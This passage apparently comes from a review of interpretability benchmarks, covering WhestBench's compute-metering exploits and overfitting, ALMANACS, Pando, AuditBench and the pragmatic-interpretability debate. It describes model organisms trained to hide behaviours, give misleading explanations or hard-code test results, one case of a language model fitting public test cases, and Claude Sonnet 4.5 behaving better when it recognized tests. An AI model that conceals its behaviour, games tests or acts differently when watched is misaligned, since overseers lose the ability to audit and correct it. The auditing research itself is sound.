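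Early versions of Flopscope also had flaws in how they counted computation. They counted 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic the same, and didn't count copying data or looking up stored values. AIcrowd says many submissions exploited these flaws. It corrected the counting rules and regraded the affected entries.

### Why Phase 2 prohibited outside arithmetic

AIcrowd first limited contestants' own code to one physical core. A contestant, thylinao, replied with an estimate that a modern core can perform 1.5 to 2 × 10¹¹ operations per second, so each operation in that code still counted as only about half an operation.

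Raising λ would have removed this discount, but at the expense of honest entries. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, andrei_bulzan's entry spent 0.17 seconds per network outside flopscope. This was less than 0.4 per cent of its running time but 12 per cent of its charged computation, so doubling λ would have made its score about 12 per cent worse. AIcrowd gave the same objection to a higher rate in *Will the private re-evaluation verify instrumented share?*

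Counting time in the score also made scores depend on the grading machines. *Recommendation*, a proposal from contestants, reports that identical code scored quite differently at different times because the machines were sometimes busier. In AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* thread, the organisers explain that they changed how they measured time, which altered every score, so they had to re-evaluate all submissions received by then.

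The proposal suggested capping the time spent outside flopscope, penalizing it more heavily, or counting only flopscope operations and forbidding other arithmetic. Phase 2 combines the first and third. AIcrowd set λ to zero and required all computation to go through flopscope. Ordinary Python may still handle loops and bookkeeping, but for no more than 0.4 seconds per network. Doing meaningful arithmetic outside flopscope breaks the rules even if the program stays under that cap.

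Automated checks run on every submission. AIcrowd may pass flagged submissions to an AI-assisted review, and a person examines any that remain unresolved. Contestants whose Phase 1 programs relied on NumPy or compiled code had to rewrite them.

Under the new rule, machine speed no longer affects how much computation is counted, but a slow machine can still push a program over the time cap. The grader then replaces the program's estimates for that network with zeros. Predicting zeros gave a mean squared error of about 0.83 in the warm-up round, so one such failure among 50 networks would add about 0.017 to the average, more than 100,000 times the score of a good Phase 1 entry. In Phase 1, the contestant pranay212 used only 56,000 of the 65,536 available pairs of sample points to avoid such failures, although the full set was more accurate in local tests.

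Even when a benchmark prohibits arithmetic outside flopscope, flopscope can miscount the computation done inside it. In Phase 1, qi_zhang5 audited the usual operations and found no undercounting. Another contestant, mliston, then disclosed that flopscope counted only about half the computation for one operation in unusual cases. The entry that relied on this was 11th on the public leaderboard, and mliston did not select it for the final evaluation. During Phase 2, contestants reported more counting errors, and AIcrowd planned to fix some of them and regrade the affected entries before teams chose their final submissions.

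Some undercounting can't be removed without overcounting the computation of other programs. For example, thylinao showed that storing true-or-false values compactly can reduce the counted computation for operations on them by a factor of up to 32. AIcrowd left the counting rule unchanged because flopscope can't distinguish these values from ordinary integers. AIcrowd treats the technique as legitimate, but ARC may adjust or disqualify an entry that uses it mainly to get around the compute budget. AIcrowd acknowledges that no automatic threshold can settle every case, so ARC reviews the code of entries in contention for a prize.

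### Fitting the public networks

Each Phase 1 submission ran on 100 networks. Its public score came from 50 of them, and AIcrowd used the other 50, which were private, to check whether performance differed between the two sets.

In marius_binner's *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (2026), a contestant pointed out that submission 321819 used the same number of operations on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones. The number should vary on both sets if the program adapts to each network, and on neither if it doesn't. The pattern therefore suggests that the program treated the public networks differently, but the counts alone don't show how or why.

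AIcrowd did not discuss that submission in its reply. In its Phase 1 update, it wrote that some submissions were clearly overfitting to the public networks, including to their names and identification numbers. The rules allowed this, but AIcrowd warned that it was unlikely to help on new networks.

A contestant may overfit without intending to. *A technique census of Phase 1* describes a log in which violeta, who was using language models to develop an entry, recorded that GPT-5.5 had fitted the public test cases. A second language model detected the overfitting in an audit.

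The public leaderboard networks may also have been easier than average. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that contestant keenanpepper compared them with 20,000 random samples from a larger public collection, and only 0.19 per cent of the samples had an average as low as theirs. If the leaderboard networks were easier, even a program that had never used them would probably do worse on a new random set.

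### How precise is the reference?

The grader compares each estimate with an average over N sampled inputs, and this average has an expected squared error of v/N. Call the true mean μ, the reference r and a contestant's estimate a. If the estimate does not depend on the reference's random error, then on average

E[(a − r)²] = (a − μ)² + v/N

Even a perfect estimate therefore has an expected measured error of v/N. AIcrowd's *How Ground Truth Is Generated* derives the official figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ from the warm-up networks' variance (v) of about 0.18 and a billion samples (N).

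Contestants could check the number of samples, N, in the first layer, where a formula gives the exact means. The variance there is about 0.68 with the contest's weights, so a billion samples should leave an error of about 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The contestant trim_qewas reports an error of 6.77 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The noise in the last layer determines the score. For Phase 1, radiant-allomancer estimated this noise at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and amalgonim estimated it at 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Plain sampling supports the lower estimate. It scored about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ with some 65,000 runs, which implies a variance of roughly 0.04 and therefore noise of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The official figure is higher because the shallower warm-up networks had a larger output variance.

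Neither estimate affects the Phase 1 ranking much. The final public leader, ednacob, had a mean squared error of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, and reference noise accounts for less than 1 per cent of that. The noise would matter more if later methods became far more accurate, since reducing it by a factor of ten takes ten times as many samples.

### Two entries removed from the top

Before the last public rescore of Phase 1, two entries were far ahead of the rest. They scored 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, about 190 and 12 times better than ednacob's score. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the rescore in August removed both. One of the entrants reappeared in 32nd place with another entry, which scored 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. Only one other score changed noticeably, by about 3 per cent.

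AIcrowd does not appear to have explained the removal publicly. Almost no other scores changed, so the reason must have applied to very few entries. No published technique accounts for the two results. In an analysis, amalgonim ruled out several families of methods and concluded that memorizing the public networks would not be enough to produce such scores. However, contestants could study only the public results of these entries, not their code.

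If the better entry had the minimum compute factor of 0.1, its mean squared error was about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is above every estimate of the noise in the reference values. Its score therefore doesn't prove that the program copied those values. An unknown technique, a flaw in the metering or some use of information about the test networks could also explain the score. Neither AIcrowd nor the census connects the two entries with submission 321819.

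### A final run on new networks

AIcrowd decides the prizes by rerunning selected submissions on new networks, which it generates from secret random seeds after the phase closes. The new networks have the same size and weight distribution as the old ones. Storing answers for particular networks therefore doesn't help a program in the rerun.

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 submission selection & Phase 2 Launch date* (2026) gave teams until one day after Phase 1 closed to choose at most two of their submissions for the rerun. If a team chose none, AIcrowd entered the team's two highest-ranked submissions from the public leaderboard. The limit matters because one contestant made 332 submissions, and the best of 332 similar programs on a fixed set of networks probably owes part of its lead to luck.

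The benchmark also needs enough new networks to detect small differences. Team Puffi's analytic correction helped on only 34 of 50 networks, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for its average reduction in error ran from 7.8 to 26.3 per cent. Fifty networks are therefore too few to confirm a similar improvement of only a few per cent. Using 200 would roughly halve the width of the interval. AIcrowd said it would use a statistical analysis to choose the number, and the original rules provide for additional networks to separate close finishers.

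The rerun was still in progress when AIcrowd announced Phase 2, and the results do not appear to be public as of early December 2026, so it is not yet clear how many of the public leads survived.

### New inputs or new networks?

The hidden names and objects in MIB's private test set should expose a circuit that works only for "Mary" and "John". But the test set uses the same language models that contestants used to find their circuits, so it would not show whether a method tuned to GPT-2 small also works on another model.

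MIB's organisers could not run that test on its submissions, because contestants hand in finished circuits or importance scores, and a circuit for GPT-2 small can't be applied to a new network. WhestBench contestants instead submit programs, which AIcrowd can run on any network of the right size.

| Safeguard | What it tests | Cost to organisers | Cost to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs, same network (MIB) | Whether a circuit still works on unseen examples | Writing hidden examples and running the submitted circuits on them | Little beyond keeping some data for validation |
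| A fixed private set of networks | Whether a program does equally well beyond the public networks | Twice as much grading for every submission | Little, though results on the set can leak information if contestants see them |
| New networks after the deadline | Whether a finished program works on unseen networks of the same kind | New reference averages and another run of each selected entry | A long wait for the ranking, and no chance to repair a failure |
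| Counting all computation | Whether programs stay within the same budget, but not whether they generalise | Maintaining prices, reviewing code and regrading | Rewriting programs and giving up other numerical software |

WhestBench can generate new networks without training because their weights are random. Computing the reference takes a billion runs, about 15,000 times as many as a contestant's budget allows, but this is affordable on graphics processors. In *Datasets with higher moments?* (2026), keenanpepper reports spending about $30 on processor time for a similar dataset. Reviewing code and correcting how much computation each operation counts for probably cost the organisers much more, since both require expert judgement.

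A circuit benchmark could adopt the same design by asking for discovery programs instead of circuits and running them on secret networks. But new networks would take far more computation to produce because they would first have to be trained on a task. Training MIB's one small network with a known circuit took 70 hours. Training secret language models from scratch would take even more computation, so organisers would probably have to fine-tune existing ones. The benchmark would then test how well a method transfers to altered models rather than to new ones.

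## Do the methods help investigators learn what a model will do?

Some benchmarks give the output of an interpretability method to a person or a language model and measure whether that reader gets better at predicting a network's answers or finding its hidden rule. These benchmarks don't require the method to produce a circuit.

### Predicting answers to new questions

Simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps a reader predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an automated benchmark for simulatability, with yes-or-no questions on 12 topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. It avoids questions with objectively right answers, because a calculus lesson would help a reader predict a good model's answers to calculus questions even though it contains nothing about the model.

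The test has four steps:

1. Record how likely the model is to answer "yes" to each training question.
2. Attach an explanation to each of these questions.
3. Show GPT-4 the ten training questions most similar to a test question, with the model's answers and the explanations.
4. Have GPT-4 estimate the probability of "yes" on the test question, and score the estimate by its KL divergence from the true probability.

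The test questions contain phrases and combinations of phrases that don't appear in the training questions. GPT-4 also gets no explanation of the test question itself, so the answer can't leak through one.

In the control condition, GPT-4 gets the same ten questions and answers but no explanations. The table shows the average divergence for two small language models (lower is better). If a model answers "yes" 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4 estimates 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.09.

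| Explanation | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question that the model answered differently | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own account of its reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The 25 tokens with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The 25 tokens with the largest integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the control. Some helped on single topics. For example, the divergence for Flan-Alpaca on sycophancy fell from 0.19 to 0.15. But Vicuna's accounts of its own reasoning made results worse on questions about situational awareness, raising the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27.

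The poor results seem to come more from the explanations than from GPT-4's ability to use them. Mills and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model being explained with a simple formula and writing the explanations themselves. A vague description of the formula cut GPT-4's divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the formula's actual weights cut it to 0.16. Ten human labellers also got no clear overall benefit from the explanations of the language model, although some explanations helped them with hiring decisions.

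However, none of these four methods traces a circuit, and nobody knew why the two models answered as they did. Later benchmarks use model organisms, so researchers can check an investigator's conclusions against the rule or behaviour they trained into the model.

### A decision tree and three kinds of explanation

For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, each according to a randomly chosen decision tree. The decisions are whether to buy a car, watch a movie or violate a safety policy. Every input lists ten fields, but each tree uses only one to four of them.

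One tree for the safety-policy task uses three fields. Suppose the input describes an unauthorized user with a trust score of 22, a request with a complexity of 85 and a risk of 90, low oversight, and no logging. The tree works as follows:

1. Oversight is low, so take the branch for low oversight.
2. Logging is off, so take the branch for no logging.
3. Risk is above 70, so answer "yes".

The user's authorization, the trust score and the complexity of the request look relevant but have no effect.

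A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions correctly. When asked why they answered "yes", these models cite low oversight, missing logs and high risk. Another third still follow the true tree when deciding, but learned to give a false explanation based on a different tree with entirely different fields, such as the user's authorization and trust score. The remaining third learned only to answer "yes" or "no", and when pressed for a reason they mostly produce nothing or make one up.

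This design addresses what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. Suppose an investigator uses a tool to amplify a direction in a model's activations, and the model then outputs its rule. If the model would have output the same rule after the prompt "yes, because", the tool did no more than prompting would, and the result doesn't show that it read the rule from the network's internals. A fair test has to compare the tool with prompting alone, and include models for which prompting doesn't work.

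They also prove a limit on what a tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the investigator already has from that input, the example decisions and any explanation the model gave. If the tool only repeats the model's explanation, I is 0 and so is the gain. A gain of 5 percentage points requires an I of at least 0.005 nats, which is small compared with the up to 0.69 nats a yes-or-no answer can carry. The limit applies to ideal investigators, who would ignore useless output, whereas real investigators can do worse with a tool than without it.

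### Which methods beat asking?

Every method in Pando gets the same ten example inputs with the model's decisions. GPT-5.1 reads these and the output of one tool, then writes a rule. GPT-4.1 applies the rule to 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly, averaged over trees of all four depths.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
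|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features, chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a search over decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model works best when it explains itself faithfully. The only white-box tools (tools that use a model's internals) that consistently help are plain gradients and RelP, a modified gradient method that also did well on MIB. When the model gives no explanation, RelP beats asking by 3.3 points and the examples alone by 4.7. When the explanation is misleading, RelP beats them by 5.6 and 3.7 points, respectively. Each average has a 90 per cent confidence interval of about 2 points either way, so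 the lead of plain gradients is less certain than RelP's.

The program in the last row never looks inside the model. It finds decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. Knowing that the rule is a decision tree helped almost as much as RelP when explanations were misleading, and more than plain gradients. Investigators can therefore get some of the benefit of looking inside a network by making better use of the same examples.

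RelP is much better at finding the relevant fields than its accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues used F1 to score the fields named in each proposed rule. F1 combines precision and recall, and is 100 only if the rule names exactly the right fields. Without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4. For trees with four fields, it raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8. Such a tree has 16 possible endings, so ten examples leave at least six unseen. The investigator also needs the thresholds. If low oversight and no logging lead to "no" at a risk of 40 and "yes" at 90, any risk threshold between those values fits the examples.

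The other tools mostly measured something irrelevant to the decision. On the car task, the field being scored, such as colour or brand, explained 47 per cent of the variation in the logit lens's scores, and whether the model's rule used that field explained another 2 per cent. For RelP, the field explained 3 per cent and whether the rule used it explained another 56 per cent. A tool can thus correctly detect that a model represents a car's colour even if colour makes no difference to the decision.

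Better prompting did not close the gap. Zhong and colleagues spent roughly $600 having Claude Code try 78 ways to improve the investigator over about 25 hours. The best version beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points of accuracy. It improved mainly in how it combined and presented existing information, and Claude Code found no new source of information about the models.

### Investigators that choose their own questions

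*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests investigators that talk to a model and decide what to try next, whereas Pando's investigators can't choose their examples. Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected results.

Each behaviour has four models. Two learned it from chat transcripts that demonstrate it and two from 40,000 fictional documents that describe it. All 56 models then learned not to confess. For half of them, this training used only good examples, in which the model keeps its secret. The other half also learned from bad examples, using a method called KTO, and confessed less often.

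The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, which can always chat with the model and usually has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts written in bulk by a helper model | 58.0% |
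| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with bulk prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else has started, with bulk prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with prompts written by the investigator | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods, which don't use the model's internals. Five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, those trained on documents and without KTO. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

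White-box tools helped with some behaviours. One of the easiest models is sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 run out of 16. With an SAE, the investigator saw active features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, raised this to 14, but two of the black-box tools with bulk prompts reached 15.

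### Good evidence that doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a fixed set of outputs from each tool and asked for ten guesses at the true behaviour. In a second test, another model judged whether individual outputs were strong evidence of that behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three reasons for it.

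Investigators never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When they could write the start of the model's reply, they often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway.

Other tools distracted investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions as those who could only chat with it. Steering toward honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and investigators pursued these false leads.

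Finally, some investigators had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that hard-codes test results, the SAE found features related to competitive programming problems. The investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check whether the model was cheating on tests. They had to think of that possibility themselves, which is harder than recognizing evidence for a known answer.

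The tools compared in AuditBench don't use equal amounts of computation. A black-box tool with bulk prompts can run 100 prompts in one call, and the investigator can suggest what they should cover. The SAE tool always returns results from the same 50 prompts. The limit of 25,000 tokens covers only what the investigator writes, so the helper model's work doesn't count toward it. AuditBench shows which of these tool setups worked best with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator, and a stronger investigator or a more flexible SAE tool could change the ranking.

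A newer white-box method has done better on a different test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Investigators who used these descriptions outperformed baselines at auditing an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful explanation, so a description could contain false claims. The researchers therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

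### How the test models were trained

The training method strongly affected how easy AuditBench's models were to investigate. Averaged across tools, success was 51.3 per cent on models trained on documents without KTO and 22.2 per cent on models trained on transcripts with KTO. On the transcript-trained models with KTO, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 points over chat alone. Many tools would have looked useful if the benchmark had included only models trained on documents without KTO.

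Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of Pando's car-buying models from the condition without explanations. The models scored about 14 per cent lower than the original Gemma on chat quality. On a test of whether a judge could tell their written reasoning from Gemma's, they scored less than half of what an indistinguishable model would.

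Retraining the models on the same rules with pairs of preferred and rejected answers largely repaired the damage. Where general knowledge and chat quality recovered most, the logit lens also tended to improve most at revealing the rule. In a separate set of 19 small models with harmless quirks, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

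This means that a poor result may partly reflect a damaged model. It doesn't overturn Pando's ranking, because a correlation with repair doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the examples alone. The damage also matters for the baseline of asking the model for an explanation. If training on single-word answers leaves a model unable to explain anything, that baseline will fail for a reason that may not apply to a capable model that is concealing something.

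Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the model has the full hidden behaviour and all the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. The aim is to find a value in between that keeps the behaviour while restoring most of the model's abilities.

### Useful results without a mechanism, and the reverse

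An investigator can find a model's hidden behaviour without learning how the network works. A tool that prompts models in bulk to continue raw text revealed the behaviour in 86.6 per cent of runs on AuditBench's easiest models. These models had learned from documents, so the tool probably works by getting them to produce similar text. The investigator then learns what the training data described, but not which components carry out the behaviour.

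Using a model's internals doesn't guarantee an explanation of the mechanism either. One of AuditBench's steering tools computes a direction from prompts that elicit confessions and adds it to the model's activations. The model then responds more as if someone had started a confession for it, so the tool is still a way of questioning the model. Mills and colleagues note that a copy of the model's weights, submitted as an explanation, would allow perfect prediction with hardly any understanding.

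A correct finding about a model's mechanism may be too incomplete to predict what the model will do. RelP often identified the fields in a four-field tree without giving GPT-5.1 enough information to reconstruct the rule. ARC's partial account of the 432-parameter network was also not enough to determine the network's accuracy.

The mechanism may also belong to a behaviour the investigator already understands. Nobody needs to know about name movers to predict that "Mary" should follow the sentence about the apple, and someone who has the program behind a compiled network can predict its output without finding the circuit. An investigator has to suspect a hidden behaviour before investigating it, and most circuit discovery methods start with a set of examples of the behaviour.

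### Practical tasks or full understanding?

These differences matter for a dispute about the goals of interpretability research. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers easily fool themselves and need "proxy tasks", measurable tasks connected to a real safety goal. Success on a proxy task must be good evidence of progress toward that goal.

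Their main evidence is their own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, they measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what anyone could do with a better score. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on SAE features to generalize better to new kinds of data, but they mostly didn't.

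Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. This made the evaluation more informative, although nobody could fully explain how the model recognizes tests. Nanda (2025) noted in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple steering had been more effective than complex methods.

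ARC, by contrast, aims for full understanding, which it has reached only on very small networks. A practical test can reveal only failures common enough to occur during the test. AuditBench's investigators can find flattery because it occurs often, but even with well-chosen questions they could not find the kind of one-in-10¹⁸ catastrophe that motivates ARC. However, ARC's approach can't yet help anyone audit a language model.

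One commenter on the essay objected to DeepMind's approach, arguing that a demand for measurable benefits may steer researchers away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their discoveries would be used. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues don't say that ambitious work should stop, and they allow for research driven by curiosity if researchers eventually check its results with a practical test.

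Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year the team had shifted from fully explaining networks toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now focuses on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in its written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalize.

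One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. If this continues, Pando's conditions with missing or misleading explanations will become more relevant to real audits, and the condition in which asking the model works best will become less relevant.

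Cammarata is more optimistic about reaching full understanding, and argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an older image network, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons are. Benchmarks like Pando could test whether neurons that are easy to interpret also help an investigator predict a model's decisions.
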